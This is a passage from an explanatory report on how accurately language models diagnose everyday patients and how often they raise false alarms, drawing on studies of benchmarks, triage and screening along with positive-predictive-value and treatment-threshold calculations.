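A larger replication gives less reason for that hope. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on three sets of questions. The hardest set came from the Clinical Challenges in the journal *JAMA*, which describe a complicated patient and ask what to do next. When the correct option was removed, GPT-4o chose "None of the Above" about 30% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 50%. The rest of the time, they picked a wrong answer. When the alternative was "I don't know", GPT-5.2 chose it only 25% of the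 time. Larger models were better at finding the right answer when it was listed, but they did not improve as much at rejecting a list of wrong ones. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) also reports a substantial drop in performance when no option is correct, for all but one of its models. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in these experiments.

Multiple-choice questions are artificial, but a similar tendency appears in free text. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on notes about 1,048 patients from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. Psychiatrists had judged about 9% of the notes too incomplete to support a diagnosis. The researchers told the models to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient, yet most models diagnosed more than 60% of the incomplete cases. Mistral 3.1 24B withheld a diagnosis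 more often, but it also refused to diagnose nearly 60% of the patients whose notes were complete enough. Because these were all hospital patients, the experiment doesn't show how models handle people who are well.

There is also evidence in the other direction. In *SUP-MIMIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the first day's measurements from intensive care patients and asked whether each patient had a particular diagnosis. The models tended to answer "no", and their accuracy was typically 30 to 50 percentage points higher when the diagnosis was absent than when it was present. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, correctly rejected 80% of the absent diagnoses but recognised only 36% of the present ones. Yu and colleagues call patients "healthy" if they don't have the named diagnosis, although everyone in the data was in intensive care.

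The conflict is probably due, at least in part, to the form of the question. A negative answer is more natural to "Does this patient have pneumonia?" than to "What does this patient have?" SDBench uses the second, open-ended form, and a worried person who types a list of symptoms into a chatbot is in effect doing the same.

### What the editors leave out

One SDBench case opens with a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina who has a fever and respiratory failure. Imaging shows lung opacities, and his haematocrit, the share of his blood made up of red cells, is 56.9%. Whoever wrote that summary already knew the diagnosis and picked a strikingly high result from the dozens of blood results such a patient has.

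In a real consultation, nobody has sorted the relevant findings from the irrelevant ones. The patient may mention the fever third, after a sore knee and a bad week at work, and leave out a recent trip because it seems irrelevant. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy object to Microsoft's comparison partly because doctors in a clinic work with incomplete information and don't know the outcome. SDBench partly answers this objection by making the agent ask for most findings. However, the Gatekeeper replies in clinical language rather than the patient's own words, and it draws on a record that the journal's editors have already tidied.

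Editing may also encourage false positives, because the odd details kept in a published case usually deserve an explanation. Everyday patients have many odd details that mean nothing, such as a slightly raised liver enzyme or a patch of skin that has been numb for years. A system that tries to explain every detail could turn these into diagnoses.

It is hard to say how much the editing helps. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) tested models on rare diseases found in real hospital notes, and they did much worse than earlier work had suggested. Presacan and colleagues found that accuracy fell when models received the psychiatric notes one section at a time instead of all at once. Multiple-choice exams help models most, by listing the possible answers. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from 2,576 questions, and the average accuracy of 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.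 Some of that drop may be artificial, since a question such as "Which of the following is true?" makes little sense without its options. SDBench has no answer options, so its scores do not depend on this help.

### Less room for a lead

A young woman who feels burning when she urinates and has no other symptoms probably has a urinary infection. Most GPs will diagnose it, so no AI can do much better.

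An AI system's lead over doctors can be no larger than the doctors' error rate. In the *Science* version of Microsoft's study, unaided doctors scored 22% on the conference cases and MAI-DxO scored 83%, a lead of 61 percentage points out of a possible 78. If doctors are right about 90% of routine patients, the lead cannot exceed 10 points, and a system that removed the same proportion of doctors' errors as MAI-DxO did on the conference cases would be ahead by about eight.

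AI models have a narrow lead, or none, on exams where human experts do well. Nananukul and Kejriwal compared the best of 14 models with published scores for human experts. The best model was 7.7 points ahead on MedQA, where experts score 87%, and 3.6 points ahead on questions about research abstracts, where experts score 78%. It was 6.2 points behind on questions from Indian medical entrance exams, where experts score 90%.

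An eight-point lead would still be valuable, since it means 80 more correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients. But it takes a larger study to detect than a 61-point lead, and the harm from unnecessary biopsies could more easily cancel its benefit. A high baseline also means accuracy could fall further if the system turns out to be worse than the doctors.

### Cases the model may have read

A model trained on the published account of the man in Argentina might identify the case from his haematocrit alone. The next patient a GP sees can't be in the training data, so any accuracy that came from recall would not carry over.

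Nananukul and Kejriwal tested whether models recalled exam questions by showing them only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The best models could do this for about a quarter of the questions, far more than chance would produce. But a capable model might sometimes infer the question from distinctive options, so the method measures familiarity only roughly. Models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct than on the others, and this gap grew to 14.5 points when the options were hidden during the test.

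Recall still cannot explain most of each model's score. Depending on the model, the models correctly answered 56% to 71% of the questions without being able to reconstruct them, and both correctly answered and reconstructed 7% to 25%. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* tested for recall more directly by comparing accuracy on published and newly written questions, and found no detectable difference.

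Microsoft's 2025 results are similarly reassuring. MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 held-out cases, most of them too recent for the models to have read, as on the other 248. Holding cases back also guards against developers adjusting their instructions to the models until they suit the cases they keep testing on.

With only 56 cases, however, the margin of error on a score of 80% is about 10 percentage points either way, so a modest benefit from memory could go unnoticed. A more basic limitation is that the held-out cases come from the same journal and were selected for difficulty and edited in the same way. They show that the system can solve new difficult cases, but they include no more everyday patients than the old ones.

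### The case for transfer

Much of the AI's ability will probably still carry over to everyday patients. Language models learn from text, and people have written far more about common diseases such as asthma than about rare ones such as tumours that lower a newborn's blood sugar. Common diseases also tend to present as textbooks describe. A system that can diagnose a disease most doctors never see would probably also recognise a common one such as shingles.

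Several studies found that models do better on common or easy cases than on rare or difficult ones. *MoBayes* (2026) sorted 49 diseases by how common they are and found that an LLM acting as a doctor did much worse on the rare ones, which the paper attributes to their scarcity in training text. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* reports that four models did well on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung condition, but much worse on a rare disease. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 98.4% of the easy questions and 93.2% of the difficult ones on Japan's national medical exam.

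*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) found that models did better on the less rare of the rare diseases, but these were also the better-known ones, so it is unclear which factor explains the difference. The difference barely shrank after an adjustment for how many cases of each disease the collection contained. However, that adjustment is only a stand-in for how often the disease appeared in the models' training data, which outsiders cannot measure. The uncertainty matters little for a patient with asthma, which is both common and well known.

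Better reasoning should also help with everyday cases. Nori and colleagues read cases where MAI-DxO and o3 alone disagreed, and noticed that MAI-DxO often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and changed course, while o3 alone seemed to stick to its first impression. Looking for contrary evidence is as useful for a headache as for an exotic infection, because a doctor who stops at the first plausible explanation makes mistakes with ordinary patients too.

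This is a strong argument that a system which beats doctors on hard cases will also be good at naming common diseases. The emergency results in the *Science* version, where MAI-DxO kept a 33-point lead, support the same conclusion.

### Naming a disease and finding none

The case for transfer concerns patients who have a disease. Plenty of text about asthma helps a model recognise asthma, but it may not help the model recognise that a breathless person has healthy lungs and is simply unfit. It could even make this harder. Medical writing about a symptom is mostly about the diseases that cause it, because doctors rarely write up a headache that soon goes away. If a model favours the diagnoses that appear most often in its training text, it may underestimate the chance that a patient has nothing serious. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the case for transfer gives no reason to rule it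 out.

*Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* illustrates a related mistake with a young woman who has a mobile breast lump. In this example, the model diagnoses breast cancer, although a fibroadenoma, a benign growth, is far more likely at her age. Cancer is the more memorable diagnosis, and the model does not account for how rare it is in such patients.

Good reasoning would prevent this error if it started from a realistic estimate of how common each disease is. In a 2023 experiment, *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, an LLM put the probability of pneumonia in a described patient at 72% before any test, when the reference range was 25–42%. The 553 clinicians did worse, with a median estimate of 80%. After a negative test, the model's estimate fell to 25% and the clinicians' only to 50%, against a reference range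 of 10–19%. A model can therefore overestimate disease and still raise fewer false alarms than the doctors it works beside. The model in that experiment is long out of date, but newer models are still weaker at probability in some tests. In the genetics comparison, models got nearly everything right, and their errors were concentrated in questions that required updating a probability with new evidence and in areas where the science was still changing.

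Psychiatry provides an example of a system that finds more disease and also reports more that isn't there. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025) compared LLMs with mental health professionals who read first-person accounts and looked for personality disorders. The best models scored higher overall than the professionals. For borderline personality disorder, the models' sensitivity was 97.9% and the professionals' was 66.7%. The study also gives F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and PPV in one number, of 83.4% for the models and 80.0% for the professionals. PPV follows from the other two figures:

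PPV = (F1 × sensitivity) / (2 × sensitivity − F1)

The models missed almost nobody with the disorder, but only about 73% of the people they diagnosed had it, compared with about 100% of those the professionals diagnosed.

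## What counts as a false positive and how many to expect

False positives are easy to count when a reader is looking for one condition, such as borderline personality disorder, and either reports it or does not. A chatbot's reply to someone with a headache is much harder to score, because it may contain a ranked list of causes, several hedges, a suggested scan and advice on how soon to see a doctor. The reply can name the right condition and still lead a healthy person to have tests. The false-positive rate can change tenfold depending on which part of the reply counts as the error.

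### One headache and four possible errors

In an invented case, a 34-year-old office worker has felt a dull pressure on both sides of her head most afternoons for three weeks. She has no warning signs, and an examination would find nothing abnormal. She has a tension headache. An LLM tells her that a tension headache is most likely, migraine is possible, and a brain tumour is very unlikely but worth ruling out. It recommends an MRI scan and a routine GP appointment.

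| Error to count | Relevant part of the reply | False positive? |
|---|---|---|
| The disease named first is one she does not have | Tension headache comes first | No |
| A serious disease she does not have appears anywhere | Brain tumour | Yes |
| The reply recommends a test or referral she does not need | MRI scan | Yes |
| Over-triage: the reply recommends more urgent care than she needs | Routine GP appointment | No if she needs an appointment, yes if she could manage at home |

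Counting only the disease named first is simple and resembles how SDBench marks a final diagnosis, but it would leave out the scan, the part of the reply most likely to cause her trouble.

Counting every serious disease mentioned in the reply as a false positive is too strict. A careful doctor might also mention tumours to explain why the patient needn't worry about one, and this would count even if the doctor advised against a scan. Almost any list of ten causes of headache would include something serious. Researchers could instead count only the diseases that a system considers more than, say, 5% likely. They would then have to ask the system for probabilities, since free text seldom includes them.

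Recommendations are closer to what happens to the patient. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored LLMs on three yes-or-no decisions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they need to see someone in person, and whether they need a test, scan or specialist referral. The correct answer to each was the majority view of three physicians. Most of the models recommended more unnecessary escalation, which the paper calls "overburden", than physicians did. If three physicians thought the headache patient could look after herself, the reply above would be wrong on all three decisions despite its correct diagnosis.

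Over-triage is measured on a scale of urgency, such as the Emergency Severity Index, which many emergency departments use and which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) counts over-triage whenever a model chooses a more urgent level than the nurse did, and reports severe overestimates separately. A patient with a real disease can be over-triaged, for example if a system sends someone with a mild chest infection to hospital. A test set made up entirely of the most urgent cases would show no over-triage, even if the system tends to overestimate urgency, because there is no higher level to assign.

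### Overdiagnosis, misdiagnosis and disputed alarms

If the headache patient's scan shows a small benign tumour that would never have grown or caused symptoms, reporting it is a true positive, because the tumour is real. It is also overdiagnosis, because finding it can only bring her worry, repeat scans and perhaps an operation. A low false-positive rate does not prevent overdiagnosis. In South Korea, thyroid cancer diagnoses rose more than sixfold between 1999 and 2008, mainly because of screening, while deaths from the disease hardly changed. Most of those patients did have cancer cells in their thyroid, and a perfectly specific test would have found them too.

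If a system diagnoses a blood clot in the lung in someone who instead has pneumonia, the diagnosis is a false positive for the clot and a false negative for pneumonia, but a true positive for a serious lung problem. MAI-DxO's errors on the conference cases were also wrong diagnoses in sick patients. Such errors can be dangerous, but these patients needed investigation anyway, whereas a false alarm in a healthy person leads to unnecessary investigation.

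Doctors may also disagree about whether an alarm was false. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes an AI agent that reviews readings from patients monitored at home. In 17 cases, the agent rated the urgency at least two levels higher than the majority of human raters had. Two experts reviewed these cases again and judged 11 of the escalations justified, six debatable and none clearly wrong. Some of the agent's ratings may well have been better than the original ones. However, a review limited to escalations can only lower the number of false positives. A fair review would also include alarms that the agent and the raters had agreed on, since some of those could turn out to be false.

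### The Ada DX estimate

An older system shows how much the definition matters. *Can a decision support system accelerate rare disease diagnosis?* (Ronicke, Hirsch and colleagues, 2019) tested Ada DX, a prototype from Ada Health that suggested diagnoses to doctors and was not a language model. It compared the findings a doctor entered with a database of diseases that physicians had compiled from the medical literature, and produced two ranked lists. The "probability" list took account of how common each disease is, while the "fit" list ranked diseases only by how well they matched the findings.

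The main study covered 93 patients with confirmed rare diseases at a clinic in Hannover, Germany. For 53.8% of them, the fit list had the right disease in its top five before the doctors made the diagnosis. The study had no control group, so the team estimated false positives from 1,246 of the company's internal test cases in internal medicine, selected to cover both common and rare diseases. The medical literature supplied 693 of these cases, and the other 553 were idealised descriptions of how a disease typically looks at the time of diagnosis. The team counted how often the fit list wrongly suggested one of the rare diseases from the main study.

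Ada DX ranked such a disease first in 1.61% of the cases (about 20) and placed at least one in the top five in 16.7% (about 208). The software, cases and diseases were the same, so the tenfold rise came from looking further down the list.

Neither figure is a false-positive rate for everyday patients. The test cases described people with a disease, often in its clearest form. Ada Health also used its internal cases to check the software continually, so its developers had probably already fixed many of the software's errors on them. The count excluded wrong suggestions of any disease outside the study, such as lung cancer. If it had included every wrong suggestion, nearly all the cases would have had one, because a list of five diseases has at least four wrong entries when the patient has only one disease. On the other hand, the probability list might have produced fewer false alarms about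 rare diseases than the fit list did.

Ronicke and colleagues describe the rate as low and say that false positives are "not necessarily problematic" in a system that reminds doctors of possibilities. That is reasonable for a specialist who can dismiss four suggestions at a glance, but less convincing for a member of the public, who may be unable to tell which of the five to ignore. The researchers recommend a suitable control group for future studies.

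### One rare disease in 100,000 patients

Even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms when a disease is rare. Suppose a disease affects 1 in 1,000 patients and a system detects 85% of cases. Among 100,000 patients, 100 have the disease and the system finds 85 of them. The number of false alarms depends on how often it wrongly flags the other 99,900.

| Specificity | True positives | False positives | Positive predictive value |
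|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85 | 9,990 | 0.8% |
| 99% | 85 | 999 | 7.8% |
| 99.9% | 85 | 100 | 46% |

With a specificity of 99%, more than nine out of ten alarms are false. Even if the system found all 100 patients with the disease, PPV would rise only from 7.8% to 9.1%. Raising specificity to 99.9% instead would increase PPV about sixfold.

The Ada DX figures allow a similar rough calculation. At the patients' first recorded visit, the correct disease was first on the fit list for 16.1% of them and in the top five for 33.3%. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 patients at an ordinary clinic had one of these diseases and that all the rates held there. Among 100,000 patients, the first suggestion would correctly identify 16 and raise a false alarm in about 1,600, for a PPV of 1%. The top five would identify 33 and raise a false alarm in about 16,700, for a PPV of 0.2%. Compared with the first suggestion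 alone, the top five would identify about twice as many of the patients with rare diseases but raise about ten times as many false alarms.

A large trial of the Galleri blood test, which looks for signs of many cancers at once, shows the same effect in real people (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test*). In the first round, the test was positive for 722 of 70,325 participants aged 50 to 77 in England. Within 12 months of follow-up, doctors found a new cancer in 419 of the 722 and none in the other 303. Specificity was 99.56% and PPV was 58.0%. With a specificity of 90%, there would have been about 6,900 false positives and a PPV below 6%.

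PPV had dropped to 45.8% by the third annual round, although specificity was almost unchanged at 99.50%. The first round had found many cancers that had gone unnoticed for years, and in the third the test detected a smaller share of the cancers that remained (26.7%, down from 37.2%). The number of false positives also depended on definitions. The main analysis counted only new cancers as true positives, so a participant whose earlier cancer had returned could count as a false positive, as could someone whose cancer was found after 13 months. The trial missed its main goal of reducing late-stage cancer diagnoses, so even the true positives did not bring the hoped-for benefit.

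### Twenty conditions at once

Unlike a blood test for one disease, an LLM considers many diseases every time someone describes a symptom, so its false reports can add up as they do over a series of laboratory tests. If a system checks a healthy person for 20 conditions with a specificity of 99% each, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. For 100 conditions it is 63%. To keep the overall rate at 5% for 20 conditions, the system would need a specificity of about 99.74% for each one. A developer who tests one disease at a time could therefore measure 99% specificity for all 20 and still release a product that gives a false report to nearly one in five healthy users.

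Madhavan, Hackshaw and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to cancer screening in *Estimating the Burden of False Positives and Implementation Costs*. They imagined ten blood tests for ten different cancers, each with a false-positive rate of 11%. Women would take all ten and men the seven relevant to them. About 62% of people without cancer would receive at least one false positive. Since some would receive several, there would be 93,289 false positives per 100,000 people in a year. A single test for all ten cancers, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, would produce 497, but it would also find fewer cancers, 298 compared with 412. GRAIL, which sells the Galleri test, funded the study and had an obvious interest in the comparison, though the funding doesn't affect how false positives add up across tests.

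The formula's estimate that 18% of healthy people receive at least one false report assumes that errors are independent, which is rarely true. With 20 conditions at 99% specificity, healthy people receive an average of 0.2 false reports each, however the errors are related. If the errors always occurred together, 1% of healthy people would receive all 20 false reports and the rest would receive none. If nobody received more than one, 20% would be affected. The true share must therefore lie between 1% and 20%, and 18% is close to the top of that range.

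An LLM's errors probably cluster somewhat, because one detail can suggest several diseases. A mention of blurred vision might lead the LLM to list a tumour, glaucoma and an inflamed artery in the same reply about a headache. Fewer people would then receive a false report than the formula predicts, but those who did would have more to worry about. A limit on the length of the answer has the opposite effect, because a system that may name only one disease cannot give any patient two false reports. Researchers can avoid assuming that errors are independent by running the whole system on healthy people and counting how many receive at least one false report.

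The chance of a false positive also grows with repeated screening. White and Algeri (2023), in *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result*, combined 116 studies of screening tests for 11 cancers and sexually transmitted infections. They estimated that a healthy person who follows American screening guidelines has an 85.5% chance of at least one false positive in their lifetime if they are a woman, and 38.9% if they are a man. These figures are for non-smokers in the groups with the fewest recommended tests. The calculation assumes that rounds of screening are independent, but a harmless feature that causes a false positive one year may well cause another the next.

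The share of healthy people who get a false positive depends heavily on how often they are tested. *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening* models a stool test with a specificity of 98%. About 18% of healthy people who take it every two years from the age of 50 will have had a false positive by 74, compared with about 30% of those who take it every year. Screening programmes set these intervals deliberately, whereas people can ask a chatbot about every ache, as often as they like.

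### Why the best rate is not zero

A system that never reports a disease has no false positives, but it misses every patient who is ill. To account for this, Yu and colleagues' intensive care benchmark pairs a patient who had a disease with a similar patient who did not, and gives credit only if the model is right about both. Always answering "no" would score 50% on individual patients and zero on pairs. GPT-4o judged 68% of the patients correctly but got both members right in only 37% of pairs.

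How many false alarms to accept depends on what each kind of error costs. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, turned this idea into a method for doctors. Let *B* be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* the harm of treating one who does not. If the probability of disease is *p*, treatment does more good than harm on average when

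*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

which is the same as

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. If the benefit and the harm are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the benefit is ten times the harm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, and a doctor who treats at that probability accepts ten unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. If the benefit is 100 times the harm, the threshold is about 1%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives malaria as an example of a low threshold. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable. But they want to be almost certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

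By this reasoning, the PPV of 7.8% in the earlier example could be acceptable. It corresponds to about 12 false alarms for each case found. That many would be reasonable if the disease were deadly and curable and a false alarm led only to a blood test, but far too many if each one led to brain surgery.

Doctors usually have a third choice besides treating and doing nothing, which is to order a test. An imperfect test splits the single threshold into two, as *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains. Below the "testing threshold", the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment threshold", the doctor should treat without waiting for a test. In between, the doctor should test and act on the result. For a test that carries no risk or cost of its own, the two thresholds are

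testing threshold = (1 − specificity) × *H* / [(1 − specificity) × *H* + sensitivity × *B*]

test-treatment threshold = specificity × *H* / [specificity × *H* + (1 − sensitivity) × *B*]

Suppose again that the benefit of treatment is ten times the harm, and that a test has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. The testing threshold is then about 1.2% and the test-treatment threshold is 37.5%. A patient with a 1 in 1,000 chance of the disease is well below the testing threshold, so she is better off without the test, even if it is free and painless. A positive result would probably be false and would lead to treatment she doesn't need. Any risk from the test itself would raise the testing threshold further.

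Researchers can use this to decide whether the MRI scan for the tension headache was unneeded. They would estimate the chance of a tumour in patients like her and compare it with the testing threshold for the scan. Without that comparison, they might call a scan unneeded only because it came back normal, which would unfairly penalise sensible tests that find nothing.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) note in *The threshold model revisited* that doctors have not used the threshold model widely, partly because its calculated thresholds often differ implausibly from those doctors use in practice. The original model also left out patients' values. In the revised version, a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much has a threshold twice as high. Two patients with the same symptoms and risk could therefore reasonably want different advice.

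How much a false positive matters also depends on local hospital capacity. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of LLM triage for Nigerian primary care, scores the same answers under three sets of penalties. One set, for places with plenty of hospital capacity, gives a penalty of 50 for a missed emergency and a small one for an unnecessary referral. Another, for places where hospitals are nearly full, gives a penalty of 8 for urgently referring a patient whom the clinic could have treated. A system could therefore be the best choice in one of these places and a poor choice in another, even with identical answers.

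### The thresholds that language models use

An LLM that advises people whether to go to hospital must apply some threshold for referral, even if nobody has specified one. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. From the two sets of answers, they inferred how many unnecessary referrals the model in effect accepted to avoid one missed emergency. This ratio varied widely between models and also changed with how much a model reasoned before answering.

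The main analysis by Yamin and colleagues used 576 written cases, including 64 clear emergencies. In an earlier study, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, had identified only 48% of the emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. Other models, given no instructions about priorities, identified 94–100%, with false-alarm rates of 12–28%. All the models tested were good at ranking the cases by risk, so much of the difference came from their thresholds for calling a case an emergency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The chatbots ranked cases by urgency in much the same order and differed mainly in their thresholds, though 763 of their 786 errors were over-triage, meaning they rated a case as more urgent than it was.

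One in nine cases in the main analysis was an emergency, probably a far higher share than among people who ask a chatbot about a symptom. If one user in 100 had an emergency, a model that caught every emergency would send about 12 people to hospital unnecessarily for each real one if its false-alarm rate were 12%, and about 28 if it were 28%.

Developers can change a model's threshold for referring patients, to some extent, by telling it how bad each kind of error is. Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly powered ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Claude Fable 5's threshold also moved in the right direction, but by less than the instructions called for.

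Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, had much less success with four smaller or older models. They gave each model the records of 768 women and asked whether the risk of diabetes was high or low, while varying the stated costs of a miss and a false alarm. A model that followed the instructions would answer "high" more often as misses became costlier and less often as false alarms did. Only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed the tests for this pattern. When no costs were stated, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 51% of the women who did not develop diabetes.

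The two studies probably differ because of the models' abilities, since Yamin and colleagues also found that GPT-5-mini hardly responded to stated costs when it answered with minimal reasoning. For models that do respond, changing the prompt can change the false-positive rate, so a rate measured under one set of instructions may not apply to a product that uses another.

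## Accuracy on emergency and common conditions

Outside puzzle cases, language models still diagnose about as well as doctors or better, but any advantage is much smaller. The evidence comes from emergency records, simulated hospital visits and written cases of common diseases. In most of these studies, researchers chose patients who had a confirmed disease or had been admitted to hospital, so false alarms in healthier people again go largely unmeasured.

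### Real patients in a Boston emergency department

One of the more realistic tests used records from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) drew 80 cases at random from a two-week period and could retrieve 79 of them. They took unedited text from the health record at three stages: triage, when a nurse decides how soon the patient should see a doctor; the emergency doctor's evaluation; and admission to a ward or intensive care. The triage text gave the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis.

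OpenAI's o1, which was new at the time, and two board-certified internists each listed up to five possible diagnoses at every stage. Two other internists had already read each patient's full record, including follow-up visits, to determine the actual diagnosis. They then scored the lists without knowing who had written them, counting a list as correct if it contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a machine, both answered "can't tell" more than 80% of the time.

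| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The version that *Science* published in April 2026 covers 76 cases and reports triage accuracy of 67.1% (51 patients) for o1 and 55.3% (42 patients) for a physician. The lead is small enough that chance could explain part of it. But o1 did at least as well as experienced doctors on hurried, unedited notes, which weakens the objection that models depend on the careful prose of medical journals.

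The later scores are harder to interpret because, by admission, the record included the treating doctors' assessment and plan, so o1 and the two physicians could read what those doctors suspected. This may be why every score rose and o1's lead over the better physician shrank from nine patients to three. The comparison doctors were internists, and emergency physicians might have done better at triage. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, since emergency decisions are often less about the exact diagnosis than about urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next.

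The random draw included only patients admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care. It therefore fairly represents admitted medical patients, but they are a small minority of emergency patients. Someone with chest pain from a strained muscle would almost certainly have gone home and been excluded. The scoring also allowed false positives, because it counted a list with the right diagnosis and four wrong ones as correct.

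In another experiment in the same paper, which is more relevant to people who are well, Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview, an early version of o1, the five primary care cases from the 2023 study of probability estimates. The older GPT-4 had overestimated the chance of pneumonia in that study. The estimates from o1-preview were similar to GPT-4's, and were clearly closer to the reference range only for a stress test for coronary artery disease. Yet on 70 conference cases, o1-preview found the exact or a very close diagnosis in 88.6%, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. The newer model was much better at diagnosing difficult cases but little better at judging how likely disease was in an ordinary patient.

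### MIRA and its eight diseases

A larger study tested whether an AI could manage a whole emergency visit. *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Kather, 2026) describes MIRA, a system that works inside a simulated hospital record. It questions a simulated patient, requests examination findings, orders tests, prescribes drugs and admits the patient with a diagnosis. MIRA uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which The Decoder notes was already outdated when the study appeared in *Nature*.

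MIRA correctly diagnosed 88.9% of 574 cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of real patients at the same Boston hospital. Each patient had one of eight diseases:

| Disease | Cases |
|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 148 |
| Cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) | 129 |
| Pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) | 90 |
| Diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) | 54 |
| Pancreatitis | 52 |
| Urinary tract infection | 49 |
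| Pneumonia | 29 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 23 |

MIRA was not given this list and had to name the disease in its own words, so it could not find the answer by ruling out the other options. Most of the eight diseases are common reasons for emergency visits, and many patients had other illnesses as well. In this respect, the cases are much closer to ordinary hospital work than the conference cases.

However, the study's selection criteria were narrow. Kather's team searched the database for the eight diseases by diagnostic code and included only patients whose disease was both the emergency department's diagnosis and the final diagnosis at discharge. Doctors then reviewed 600 of the cases and removed 26 that lacked essential evidence, such as a chest X-ray for pneumonia. The team explains that neither MIRA nor a doctor could fairly be expected to diagnose a disease that appeared only days later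 or whose key test was missing from the record. Requiring the two diagnoses to match is sensible for a fair comparison, but it also excludes patients whose first diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

Kather's team compared MIRA with four board-certified physicians on 311 of the cases, with one physician per case. The physicians had 7 to 11 years of experience and worked with the same simulated patients and the same information. According to the study's supplement, there were 48 cases that only MIRA diagnosed correctly and 18 that only the physician did, so MIRA led by 30 cases, or 9.6 percentage points. Its lead over an earlier group of four residents and two specialists was 50 cases, or 16.1 points.

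MIRA's overall lead over the board-certified physicians is unlikely to be due to chance, but it varied by disease. It was largest for pancreatitis, where only MIRA was right eight times and only the physician was right once. For pancreatic cancer, each was right three times when the other was wrong. For pulmonary embolism, this happened three times for MIRA and twice for the physician. None of the differences for individual diseases was statistically significant after correcting for testing eight diseases separately.

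TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) describes its experiments as retrospective simulations and presents MIRA as a co-pilot for doctors. The simulation probably made history-taking easier than it is with real patients. One referee objected that the simulated patient, a language model working from a summary written after the hospital stay, in effect gave a perfect history. In response, the team checked 933 conversations and found none in which the patient gave the diagnosis away, though 31 revealed the results of earlier investigations. This check does not show that the simulated patient was as vague or forgetful as a real one.

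The researchers also tested MIRA with patients who were harder to interview. On 80 cases, its accuracy was 94% with the standard patient. It fell to 86% when the patient insisted they were healthy, to 88–89% when the patient spoke only French or only German, and to 92% when the patient was anxious. With so few cases, none of these drops was statistically significant after correction, but nearly all the changes went in the same direction. Patients who play down their symptoms or struggle with the language are common in clinics.

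### Patients MIRA could have sent home

Two referees asked how MIRA would handle patients who did not need admission, since the main study included only inpatients. Kather's team replied that MIMIC-IV does not record the history or physical examination of patients sent home directly from the emergency department. MAI-DxO's emergency cases come from the same hospital as MIMIC-IV's records, so they too are more likely to be mostly admitted patients.

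To fill the gap, the team built 80 new cases from 20 templates, half about pneumonia and half about pulmonary embolism, under a physician's supervision. Some patients needed admission and others could safely go home, and MIRA could now choose whether to admit or discharge them.

| | Pulmonary embolism | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Needed admission and MIRA admitted them | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 |
| Could go home but MIRA admitted them | 6 of 20 | 3 of 22 |
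| Specificity for needing admission | 70% | 86% |

MIRA admitted every patient who needed it, but also admitted nine of the 42 who did not (21%). Few of these studies provide a false-positive rate, and this one covers only the admission decision. It is also imprecise. Because each template produced four similar cases, specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 94% for pulmonary embolism and from 68% to 100% for pneumonia. *Evaluating GPT-4o for emergency disposition of complex respiratory cases with pulmonology consultation* mentions that GPT-4 also often overestimated the need for admission in earlier large evaluations.

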